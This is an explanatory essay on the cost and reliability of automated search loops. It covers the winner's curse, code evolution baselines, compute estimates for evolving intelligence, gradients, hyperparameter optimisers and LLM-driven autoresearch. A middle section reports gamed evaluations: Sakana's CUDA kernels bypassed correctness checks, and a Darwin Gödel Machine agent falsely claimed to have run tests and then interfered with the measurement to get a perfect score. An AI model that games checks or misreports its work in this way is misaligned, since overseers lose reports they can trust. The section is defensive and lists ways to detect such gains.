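A search can reduce the winner's curse without running more tests by trying fewer variants on more tasks each. In the earlier example, testing 100 variants on 50 tasks each took 5,000 task runs and gave the winner a real lead of 1.5 points. The same number of runs could cover ten variants on 500 tasks each. The noise would fall to 2.1 points, and the winner would score 4.4 points above average, with a real lead of 2.1 points.

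Testing in stages works better still. Suppose all 100 variants get 50 tasks each, and the ten with the best scores then get 500 new tasks each. The true score of the second-stage winner is about 3 points above average. Dividing the same 10,000 task runs equally among the 100 variants would give a real lead of only 2 points. The first stage is too noisy to find the best variant, but it can select finalists that are on average about a point better than the whole group, and the second stage can then choose among them more reliably.

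The winner's second-stage score is still more than 2 points too high on average, because it is again the best of ten noisy scores. Measuring the winner's quality without this bias requires testing it on tasks that were not used in either selection.

Hu and Tang tried such a final check, scoring the original and final instructions on 64 new items. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 items normally uses. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is as large as many of the gains, and they estimate that reliably detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

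*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate way to report results, called SIREN. After the search ends, its best candidates form a fixed shortlist. SIREN then repeatedly splits a separate pool of tasks in two, uses one part to set each candidate's weight, and measures the candidates on the other. Averaging over many splits makes the result depend less on any one of them.

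In the main experiments, the number that SIREN reports is close to the average performance of the whole shortlist, because a candidate that scores 60% gets only 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 50%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate need not match the performance of the candidate that the search itself would choose. For someone who plans to use a single variant, a fresh test of that variant is a more direct measure of its performance.

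### Independent samples against evolutionary search

Many systems now use a language model to write variants of a program and apply selection to decide which programs the model sees next. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested how much this selection adds. They compared such systems with two much simpler methods:

- The first asks the model for many programs independently and keeps the best one at the end.
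- The second asks for a batch of programs, then shows the model three random programs from that batch that ran successfully and asks for more. After ten batches it starts again from nothing.

Neither method uses scores to choose parents. The main test was nine mathematical problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Each method had $20 per problem, which paid for up to 2,000 independent programs, about 1,200 programs in the sequential version, or 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system.

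Independent sampling tied ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems and beat it on two. The sequential method tied it on two and beat it on four. The simple methods also took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can write and test many programs at once.

The results on two other sets of problems were similar. These are the numbers of problems on which each simple method matched or beat the more complex system:

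| Problems | Complex system | Independent samples | Sequential samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems, $20 each | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten machine learning competitions, 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten hard optimisation problems, 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Independent sampling did badly in the machine learning competitions, where first attempts almost never ran without errors, so the researchers had to let both simple methods repair their programs until they worked. Building on earlier attempts helps there, even without selection by score.

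The mathematical comparison has weaknesses. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because each run was expensive, so luck may have decided some of the close results. The researchers also gave every method a prompt with little mathematical advice. With its usual circle-packing prompt, which includes expert hints, ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in all three runs, compared with one in three with the plain prompt. The same hints made both simple methods worse.

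Rewriting the problem helped more than any of the search methods. On a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, where lower is better, all the methods lowered the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all the methods reached 0.3482. None of the systems could have made that change, because each searched only within the problem it was given.

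Gideoni and colleagues also tested searches for agent harnesses, where noise was the main difficulty. Each harness was a procedure that could call a small language model up to ten times to answer a competition maths question. The searches compared harnesses on 30 questions from 2024, each asked three times, and the researchers then tested the winners on 30 questions from 2025. Every winner did worse on the new questions than a simple majority vote among the model's own answers.

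The winners' accuracy fell by more than 10 points from the 2024 questions to the 2025 questions, while the majority votes' accuracy fell by about 5. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that doesn't explain why the winners' accuracy fell more. When the researchers ran the winning harnesses ten times on the 2024 questions, the harnesses were less accurate than they had been during the search. Independent sampling's apparent lead over ShinkaEvolve also disappeared, and in a comparison of single runs the two methods were about equally likely to win.

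Retesting the best 20% of the harnesses with more repetitions solved much of the problem. Independent sampling then produced a harness that did about as well as a majority vote among ten answers. This better harness had already been generated during the search, but it wasn't selected because another one scored higher by chance.

These experiments show that using scores to pick parents often adds little when a good language model writes the programs and the budget is small. They do not show that selection is unnecessary, because both simple methods still test every program and keep the best, and the sequential one also discards programs that fail to run. The programs could also search for a good solution themselves for up to five minutes, so some gains accumulated within a single sample.

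The samples also came from a model trained on a large amount of code and mathematics, so they were not blind guesses. Even the first attempt contained far more information than selection could supply. Choosing the best of 2,000 programs conveys at most 11 bits, hardly enough to specify two characters of text.

### Scores that rise for the wrong reason

The loop keeps any change that raises the score, whatever the reason. Suppose the variants' quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, but one variant in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the test that adds 20 points to its score. The best of 1,000 variants that don't use the flaw gains about 6.5 points, so a variant that does use it is selected whenever one appears. The chance that at least one appears is 10% with 100 variants, 63% with 1,000 and almost 100% with 10,000. A larger search is therefore more likely to end with a false success. Repeating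 the same test does not help, because the flaw raises the score every time.

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models and evolutionary search to speed up CUDA kernels, the small programs that run on Nvidia's chips. The company reported faster versions for 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times and some of 50 times or more. Outside testers could not reproduce the claimed gains. According to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that a flaw in its evaluation code had let the system avoid the check for correct results in a number of cases.

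Sakana's researchers later studied how much such flaws can distort the results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), they ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard benchmark for this kind of work. The average speed-up was 3.13 times on all tasks, but 1.49 times after they removed the tasks with known flaws. Some kernels had passed the benchmark's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

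The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a similar false success when it was asked to correct a fault in its coding agent, which sometimes claimed to have run software tests when it had not. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the researchers measured this fault automatically. Some of the resulting changes addressed the fault, but one agent got a perfect score without fixing it because its change interfered with the measurement. The researchers noticed because the system keeps a record of every change.

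Selection depends only on the score, so neither case requires the system to have intended to cheat. A random change with the same effect would also have been selected. But a language model is much more likely than a random number generator to write a change that exploits a flaw, because it can read code and its training data may include similar tricks. Random changes to a model's weights can still exploit a lenient or narrow test, as with the RandOpt variants that gained points by putting their answers in the right format.

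Several checks can expose such gains:

- **Change the conditions.** Lange and colleagues test each kernel with different inputs and starting values, so a program that works only for the benchmark's own examples fails.
- **Measure the same thing in another way.** They also time kernels by several methods and use separate profiling tools to see what the chip is doing. A flaw in one timer is unlikely to affect all of them.
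- **Investigate gains that are too large.** If earlier variants had a spread of 2 points, the best of 1,000 should be about 6.5 points above average. A lead of 20 points would almost never occur by chance under a bell curve, so it is either a rare discovery or a fault in the test.
- **Read the winning change.** A record of every change lets people see whether it affects the system's ability or only the measurement.
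- **Keep the scoring code out of reach.** A variant that cannot alter the test or its records has fewer ways to produce a false score.
- **Let someone else repeat the test.** Outsiders with their own equipment and code exposed the AI CUDA Engineer's false speed-ups within days.

Language models can do part of the reading. Lange and colleagues tuned models to find faulty kernels, and on sets of 30 examples the models were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error. That is accurate enough to decide which kernels to test first, but about one judgement in four or five would be wrong.

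A check also becomes less informative once the search uses it to choose variants. If the loop rejects every variant that fails the new inputs or the second timer, it will still keep any variant that passes both because of some other flaw. At least one check therefore has to stay outside the loop until the search ends.

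## Adding up the cost of a whole search

The cost of a search is the product of three numbers:

total cost = gains wanted × trials per gain × cost per evaluation

The number of trials per gain is one divided by the hit rate. This formula leaves out the effort of making the variants, which is usually small by comparison.

As a system improves, further improvement tends to take more gains, more trials per gain and more tasks per trial. On the hidden string of 100 bits, a gain takes about 6 trials when 50 bits are wrong and about 270 when only one is. Later gains also tend to be smaller, so the same total improvement takes more of them, and each one is harder to distinguish from noise. If the typical gain and the hit rate both fall by half, the same improvement takes twice as many gains, twice as many trials per gain and four times as many tasks per trial, which is 16 times as many tasks in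 total.

Running tests in parallel saves time but not computation. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, tried this with a search designed by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A language model edits a small training script and tests each edit with a five-minute training run on one GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training. With 16 GPUs, the search took about 8 hours to reach a result that took 72 hours in a simulated search with one GPU. That is about nine times as fast, but it used about 128 GPU-hours instead of 72. Tests that start together can't build on each other's results, which probably explains the extra computation.

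Extra chips also can't shorten a single test below a certain length. If a training run takes three months and each gain has to build on the one before, 20 gains take five years, however many variants run side by side.

### Three budgets

In *The Karpathy Loop*, Kahn (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes worth keeping. That is 35 trials per kept change, or about 3 GPU-hours. Willison (2026) gives a price of about $73 for three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or $3 per GPU-hour. At that price, a kept change costs about $9 and the whole search $175. A language model proposed the changes, so random edits to the same script would presumably need many more trials.

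The search costs far more if each trial requires training a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At that scale, one gain would take 35 runs, or 1.75 × 10^28 FLOP, and the whole search of 700 runs would take 3.5 × 10^29 FLOP. At $3 per GPU-hour, with H100s running at 40% of their top speed, each run would cost about $1 billion and the whole search more than $700 billion. This still assumes that one change in 35 helps, which may be too optimistic for a model that experts have already tuned.

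The third budget is for evolving intelligence from simple beginnings. Cotra (2020) estimated in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* that all animal brains together have performed about 10^41 FLOP since the first neurons appeared.

To compare the three budgets, we assume that the world's AI chips in 2026 are equivalent to 30 million H100s, a rough figure that could be wrong by a factor of several. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in typical training work, so the world's chips could perform 3 × 10^22 FLOP per second, or about 10^30 FLOP in a year.

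| Search | Trials | FLOP per trial | Total FLOP | Time on all the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small training script | 700 | 3 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^20 | 0.007 seconds |
| Frontier model | 700 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^29 | about 4 months |
| Intelligence from simple beginnings | about 10^31 | about 10^10 | 10^41 | about 100 billion years |

The times assume that every chip runs at top speed. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, the frontier search would take all of them about 11 months.

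The number of trials in the last row assumes that Cotra's typical animal, a tiny worm, lives for about ten days. An H100 would simulate one such life in a hundred-thousandth of a second. Evolution takes so much compute because of the number of lives, unlike the frontier search, where each trial takes a lot of compute.

### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

Some philosophers and engineers have argued that human-level AI must be feasible because blind evolution produced human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined this argument and estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat the process:

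1. **Choose what to simulate.** Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so the simulation can leave out everything before them. It has to include brains, because testing a variant for intelligence means letting its brain develop, learn and think.
2. **Count the neurons.** About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, they would have 10^24 in total. Most insects have far fewer, so this is a generous figure. Multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10^25.
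3. **Price each neuron.** A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOPS. More abstract models need 100 to 1,000 times less, while a standard model of a neuron's electrical behaviour needs 1.2 million FLOPS and the most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more than that.
4. **Speed it up.** Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year of computing multiplies the required speed by 10^9.

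Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this would take a computer running at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS for a year. The top of the range follows from their figures, but the bottom doesn't. Their least demanding neuron model needs about 1 FLOPS, and 10^25 × 10^9 × 1 is 10^34, a thousand times the figure they give.

The fastest supercomputer at the time had 10^16 FLOPS, and computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. Shulman and Bostrom write that even a century of such growth would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer would then have about 10^31 FLOPS, which almost reaches the bottom of their published range but is a thousand times too slow for the bottom of the corrected range. Under the assumption above, all the world's AI chips in 2026 are about 300 billion times too slow for the bottom of the corrected range.

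### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra's report tried to forecast when people could afford to train AI with as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She used several biological quantities as reference points, or anchors, to estimate the computation required. The largest is the evolution anchor.

She multiplies three numbers. Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. She takes the nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor and assumes its nervous system performs 10^4 FLOP per second. For the average population she uses 10^21 animals, which is within the range of 10^20 to 10^22 estimated for nematodes alive today. The product is 10^41 FLOP.

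Humans today perform almost as much computation as the worms by this measure, since 7 billion brains at 10^15 FLOP per second come to 7 × 10^24. But there were very few humans for most of history, so they hardly affect the total.

Shulman and Bostrom's range is a computing speed sustained for a year. The corrected range, converted to a total, is 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's figure is close to the bottom of that range, even though she counted worms and they counted insects. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the bottom of the range depends on a neuron model that needs extremely little computation. The total would be 3 × 10^44 FLOP with the simple model that needs 1,000 FLOPS.

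Cotra gave a 10% probability to the evolution anchor being the best guide to how much compute training would take with the methods of 2020, 10% to training needing more than that, and 80% to it needing less. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra anticipated the AI boom, but her main forecast, centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. That suggests she overestimated the compute needed overall. It is only weak evidence about the compute needed to evolve intelligence from scratch, because most progress since 2020 came from using gradients, not random variation.

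### How much a directed search could save

Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a better brain uses more energy and often takes longer to mature, so natural selection may act against it. In a dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Much of selection acted on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Cotra adds that animal populations were probably much larger than a search needs, and that survival is a noisy test of ability.

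An engineer could avoid many of these inefficiencies by testing for intelligence directly, with gradually harder problems and tests much shorter than an animal's life. Two others on Shulman and Bostrom's list are harder to remove. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, and it doesn't use what one mutation reveals about similar ones. A plain generate-measure-select loop has both problems. Fixing them requires using earlier results to choose new changes, so the changes are no longer purely random.

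Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and that they have no good basis for choosing. Applied to Cotra's total, these savings give very different answers:

| Saving | FLOP remaining | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10^36 | a million years on all the world's AI chips |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 10^31 | ten years on all the world's AI chips |
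| 25 orders of magnitude | 10^16 | ten seconds on one H100 |

The last row isn't believable, because AutoML-Zero used far more than 10^16 FLOP just to evolve a learning algorithm for tiny images.

Cotra argues that a search could need far less computation than evolution did, mainly because AI systems already do things that took evolution much more. Her example is AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Training it took about 10^23 FLOP, which by her figures equals the computation in a hundredth of a second of evolution. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar would be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. By the same measure, training Grok 4 took as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution.

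These comparisons show that people can train useful systems with far fewer resources than evolution could. But both systems learned through gradients in networks people had designed, so the comparisons provide little evidence about how much a better metric would reduce the resources needed for a search that still relied on random changes.

### Why the true cost could be higher

Both estimates count only what happens inside brains. A simulation would also have to compute the bodies, weather, predators and laws of physics that evolution already had. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review by Ahuja and Schmidt from a mentorship programme, collects several attempts to include this computation. One adds between 5 × 10^27 and at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. In another, simulating every molecule on Earth takes 10^60 FLOP.

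A third estimate starts from the energy that Earth has received from the Sun. Using all of it for computation, as efficiently as physics allows, would give 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt argue that living things are much less efficient. They repeat the calculation and get an upper limit of 6 × 10^40 FLOP with the efficiency of a human brain and 2 × 10^40 FLOP with that of a whole human body, both slightly below Cotra's estimate. These are limits on how much computation living things could have done. Imitating them on a computer could take more, since simulating a single neuron in detail can take 10^10 FLOPS.

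The simulated environment probably doesn't need to be very realistic. Shulman and Bostrom expect that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would work better than a close copy of nature. Using real robots would remove the need for a simulation, but they would have to operate in real time, so repeating important steps in evolution could take millions of years.

A search that had to start before nervous systems evolved would also take more computation. Yampolskiy, who partly blamed a shortage of computing power for the lack of evolved software, quotes Mahoney's DNA-based estimate. About 10^31 cells, each with a million DNA base pairs and dividing about every million seconds, would have copied 10^48 base pairs in 3 billion years. The total rises to about 10^50 operations if it includes the other work cells do with their genes. Most of these operations kept bacteria alive, and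 a computer does not need to repeat them.

### The observation selection effect

All these estimates treat Earth's history as a typical run, but people could only have evolved on a planet where the run succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the possibility that it evolves on only one in 10^1000. In both cases, every civilisation will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, in which the evidence people see depends on their being there to see it.

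If a run succeeds with probability q, a search needs 1/q runs on average. If only one in a million Earth-like planets produces intelligence, the expected compute rises from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. That is also the highest figure Ahuja and Schmidt list for the objection that intelligence rarely evolves. Cotra puts only a 10% probability on needing more compute than the evolution anchor, but her reasons don't address this objection.

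How much the existence of humans reveals about q depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all observers of their kind. Every such observer sees that intelligence evolved, whether it is common or rare, so the observation doesn't favour either possibility. The *self-indication assumption* adds that people should favour theories under which more observers exist. If intelligence is common, there are 10^1000 times as many planets with observers as there are if it is rare, so this assumption multiplies the odds that it is common by 10^1000.

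Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Even under the self-indication assumption, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, so one run might not be enough.

Under the self-sampling assumption, abilities that evolved outside the human line are better evidence, since humans would exist with or without them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory and tool use independently. Crows did too, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. These cases suggest that evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system did not take extraordinary luck.

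We can't tell from these animals how hard the whole process was. They all inherited nervous systems, which evolved only once, and that step could have been extremely lucky. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence either, which may be because the last step is hard or because the first species to take it prevents others from doing so.

### When small models can stand in for large ones

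A search on small models can take far less compute than one on frontier models. Kahn quotes Karpathy's proposal that AI laboratories should use groups of agents to tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". Suppose a laboratory wants to find the best of 700 changes. It could test each one with a thousandth of the compute of a full training run, then the best 70 with a hundredth each, the best seven with a tenth each and the winner with a full run. This would take as much compute as 3.1 full runs, or 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, while testing every change at full size would take 700 runs.

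Testing changes on a small model works only if the changes that help small models also tend to help large ones. Suppose the effects at the two sizes follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. The best of 1,000 changes on the small model will be 3.2 standard deviations above average on that model, but only 1.6 above average on the large one. Testing 12 changes at full size would do equally well, but would take 12 times as much compute as the 1,000 small tests if each small test takes a thousandth of the compute of a full-size one. With a correlation of 0.1, the change chosen on the small model would be only 0.3 standard deviations above average on the large model, and choosing the better of two changes at full size would give a larger gain.

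Karpathy's run provides some evidence that changes carry over to larger models. He found the 20 changes on a 12-layer model and applied them to one with 24 layers, which trained 11% faster, an average of about 0.6% per change. The larger model was still small by current standards, and the combined result doesn't show how many of the 20 changes helped. Some may have done nothing or slowed training. Karpathy acknowledged that the process would be much more complex at a frontier laboratory's scale, where the training code is far longer than the 630 lines his agent worked with.

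The length of training can matter as much as the size of the model. Real and colleagues' searches evolved a falling learning rate far more often when training was short. A five-minute test could similarly favour changes that speed up early learning and miss ones that help only after weeks. Retesting the best changes in longer runs would reveal which ones help only early on, but it would not recover the slower ones, because the search would already have discarded them.

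Small models are a poor substitute for large ones when an ability hardly exists at small scale, as with Gan and Isola's random changes to weights. Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar doubt about animals. Octopuses and crows may be clever because of brain mechanisms that can't be scaled up to human-level intelligence, just as chess programs beat every human player with methods that have little other use.

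## Using informed changes instead of random ones

A loop that tests one random change at a time shows only whether each variant beat its parent, which is at most one bit of information per test. An informed search can get more information from each test, as gradient-based and model-based optimisers do. It can also start from a better guess, as when a language model proposes a change that has worked in similar systems.

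### Gradients

A neural network is a long chain of simple operations, and calculus gives the slope of each one. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes together, starting from the error and working back towards the input. Take a network with only two weights. It multiplies the input x by w₁ to get h, then multiplies h by w₂ to get the output y. Its error is (y − t)², where t is the right answer. With x = 2, w₁ = 3, w₂ = 0.5 and t = 1, h is 6, y is 3 and the error is 4. The backward calculation has four steps:

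1. The error changes by 2(y − t) = 4 for each unit of change in y.
2. The output y changes by h = 6 for each unit of w₂, so the slope for w₂ is 4 × 6 = 24.
3. The output y changes by w₂ = 0.5 for each unit of h, so the slope for h is 4 × 0.5 = 2.
4. The value h changes by x = 2 for each unit of w₁, so the slope for w₁ is 2 × 2 = 4.

The calculations for both weights reuse the result of the first step, and this reuse is why the method needs little computation in large networks. On the forward pass, a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights once. On the backward pass, it does two multiplications of the same size, one to find the slopes for its own weights and one to pass slopes back to the previous layer. Computing all the slopes takes about as much computation as three forward passes, however many parameters the network has.

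Finding the same slopes by trial would mean changing one weight at a time. A model with 7 billion weights would need 7 billion forward passes, plus one for the unchanged model. Changing all the weights at once, at random, takes only one pass, but it gives a single number that mixes the effects of 7 billion changes.

On the smooth bowl with n parameters, the random loop takes about 3.4n evaluations to halve the distance to the bottom, or 3.4 billion for a billion parameters. The gradient of a round bowl points directly away from the bottom, so one step of the right length in the opposite direction reaches it. If the bowl curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another, gradient descent with a well-chosen step size takes at most about 35 steps to halve the distance, which is about as much compute as 105 forward passes. The number of steps depends on how stretched the bowl is, not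 on the number of parameters.

In real training, engineers estimate the slopes from small batches of examples, and the landscape is not a bowl. Evolution strategies can also compete with gradient methods on some tasks once a model is well trained, as the Countdown results showed.

### Where there is no gradient

A slope measures the effect of a very small change, so it exists only for things that can change by very small amounts. No program lies halfway between one that contains `>` and one that contains `<`, and a network can have 12 layers or 13 but not 12.001.

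Exam scores have a similar problem. A tiny change to one weight usually leaves every answer the same, so the slope of the score is zero almost everywhere. Training methods follow the slope of a smooth quantity instead. Pretraining raises the probability of the correct next token. PPO and GRPO raise the probability of answers that scored well, so they need the slope of the probability but not of the score.

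A whole training run is a borderline case. Each step is a calculation, so in principle the final error has a slope with respect to settings such as the learning rate. But backpropagation would need the network's state at every step, and slopes computed through thousands of steps tend to vanish or grow out of control. Engineers therefore usually treat the run as a black box that takes in settings and returns a score. For a black box, the alternatives to random variation are to learn from earlier trials or to use knowledge from elsewhere.

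### Optimisers that learn from earlier trials

Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. Two standard methods for tuning them are TPE and CMA-ES.

TPE, short for tree-structured Parzen estimator, learns where good settings tend to be:

1. Run some random trials.
2. Divide all trials so far into a small group with the best scores and a larger group with the rest.
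3. Put a small bell curve around each trial and add the curves up within each group. This gives one density for good trials, l(x), and another for poor ones, g(x).
4. Draw some candidates from l(x) and test the one with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x).
5. Add the result to the record and go back to step 2.

Suppose the best trials had learning rates near 0.02 and the others were spread more widely. The ratio of the good density to the poor density might be 6 at 0.02 and a quarter at 0.1. TPE will then test 0.02, and if the result is bad, the poor density there will rise. TPE also comes to avoid settings that crash, because failed trials count as poor ones.

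CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) still draws variants at random but changes the distribution they come from. It stores the centre of the search, a step size, and a covariance matrix, which describes which settings should vary a lot and which should vary together. In each round it draws a group of variants, moves the centre towards the best ones, and stretches the distribution along the directions that led to them. The step size grows when successive moves point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out.

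The matrix lets the search take longer steps in the shallow directions of a stretched bowl. But a full matrix for n settings contains n(n + 1)/2 separate numbers, or 105 for 14 settings and 5 × 10^17 for a billion weights. The full method is therefore practical only for relatively small searches.

Neither optimiser uses any knowledge of what the settings mean, so each rules out very large networks only after trials fail, though any engineer could have predicted that such networks would not fit in memory.

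### Lenat and Chaitin on informed variation

The AI researcher Douglas Lenat argued in the early 1980s that a search should use "plausible generate and test", in which rules of thumb, or heuristics, suggest which changes are worth trying and tests then choose among them. He speculated that natural evolution had come to work this way too, with DNA encoding something like heuristics for promising mutations.

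Lenat's program AM searched for interesting mathematical concepts by modifying short definitions in the programming language Lisp. He and John Seely Brown later concluded that its success depended partly on Lisp, because small edits to such definitions often produced another meaningful concept. Some of the knowledge that made the changes plausible was therefore in the notation. This fits the evidence from Avida and Python that the hit rate depends on how a system is written.

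*To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (Chaitin, 2010) calculates how much faster a search could be in an idealised model if its changes were chosen instead of random. Each organism is a program that outputs a whole number, and programs with larger outputs are fitter. The search keeps one organism at a time and replaces it whenever a mutation produces a fitter one. The goal is to reach roughly the largest number that any N-bit program can output.

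| Type of search | Growth in the number of mutations tried | For N = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, starting afresh each time | 2^N | 10^30 |
| Random mutations, with gains that accumulate | about N² | 10,000 |
| Mutations chosen in the best order | N | 100 |

The faster methods use a number called Ω, the probability that a program made of random bits will eventually stop. Its first N binary digits are enough to calculate a number of roughly the required size. An organism stores an underestimate of Ω, and mutation k adds 2^−k to it. If the new estimate is still below Ω, the new program outputs a larger number and the search keeps it. If the estimate is too high, the program runs forever and the search rejects it.

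A designer can try mutations 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, and each test settles one more binary digit. A random search has to wait for each of these mutations to turn up in turn. In Chaitin's model, each mutation is a program, and a mutation of b bits has probability 2^−b. Mutation k needs only slightly more bits than the number k, so it turns up about once in every k tries, or somewhat less often. The total wait for mutations 1 to N therefore grows slightly faster than N².

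The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the model has an oracle that can tell whether any program will ever stop, which no computer can do in general. The model uses the oracle to compare organisms and to discard mutations that never finish, and Chaitin considers the second use questionable. The other assumption is that a mutation can be any program, so it can run the organism, analyse the result and write a new organism from it. When Chaitin's earlier model allowed only changes to a few adjacent bits, he could not prove that gains would accumulate.

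Chaitin's N² is only an upper estimate of the time random mutations need, so it doesn't prove that they must be slower than chosen ones. His model does show that random search can be fast if useful changes are common among the ones it draws. In practice, the difficulty is finding a source of changes where useful ones are common.

### Language models and autoresearch

Language models are one source of informed changes. Their training data include research papers and a lot of code, so the changes they propose often resemble ones that people have found useful. They can also edit any part of a program, whereas TPE and CMA-ES can only change a given list of settings.

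The best-known example is Karpathy's autoresearch, which kept 20 of about 700 changes and made a larger model train 11% faster. Kahn also reports that Tobias Lütke, Shopify's head, ran the system overnight on a model for company data and got a 19% gain from 37 experiments. Karpathy claimed that a group of such agents could improve "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". In Karpathy's own run, the agent was improving a separate, much smaller model, so the run was not recursive self-improvement.

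Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automatic tuning of machine learning systems, which large companies had used for years. Karpathy answered that the older search for network designs was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent wrote arbitrary code, learned from previous experiments and could use the internet. But TPE and CMA-ES also learn from previous experiments, and neither a kept change nor an 11% gain shows whether the language model did better than these optimisers would have.

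### A direct comparison

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Karpathy's own task, which is to improve the training of a language model with about 50 million parameters. Each trial trained the model for five minutes on one GPU, and each method had 24 hours of training time. The researchers ran every method with three random seeds.

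The metric was loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode one byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Karpathy's default settings gave about 0.991. A script extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training code, and the researchers chose a range for each. Most methods could change only these 14 settings, but two of the language-model agents in the table could rewrite the whole training script.

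| Method | Could change | Best loss (mean) | Standard deviation across seeds | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | any code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | any code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
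| CMA-ES with Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |

Random search improved the model by 0.0037, only about a quarter of TPE's gain of 0.0142. It drew every setting uniformly from its whole range instead of making small changes to the best settings so far. A loop that made such changes might have done better, especially since the defaults were already good.

Random search fell behind TPE mainly because its working trials tested worse settings. Ferreira and colleagues emphasise that the best methods avoided running out of memory, but this can't be the main reason for the gap. A failed trial ended within 30 seconds, so random search still completed about 250 working trials, compared with about 280 for TPE. The Qwen agent that could change only the 14 settings almost never ran out of memory, yet it scored worse than random search because it stayed very close to the defaults.

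The differences among the top methods are harder to interpret. TPE's lead of 0.0002 over Opus is about a tenth of the standard error for three seeds, so the two were effectively tied. CMA-ES on its own had one run at 0.9741, better than TPE's average, and another as poor as 0.9829. The hybrid's lead over TPE is about twice its standard error, but with so few runs this is suggestive, not conclusive.

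In the hybrid, called Centaur, CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial. In 30% of trials, a language model receives the proposal, the optimiser's centre, step size and covariance matrix, and the best and most recent results. It can then replace the proposal, and nearly always does. CMA-ES updates on every result, including results from replaced proposals.

In one case, CMA-ES suggested batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and switched to a form of attention that needs less memory. These changes produced a new best score. But in the seed that the researchers examined in detail, the model's proposals were no more likely to succeed than the optimiser's, as only 6 of the model's 88 trials set a new record, compared with 18 of the optimiser's 187. The model's proposals may still have helped by moving the search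 to better regions.

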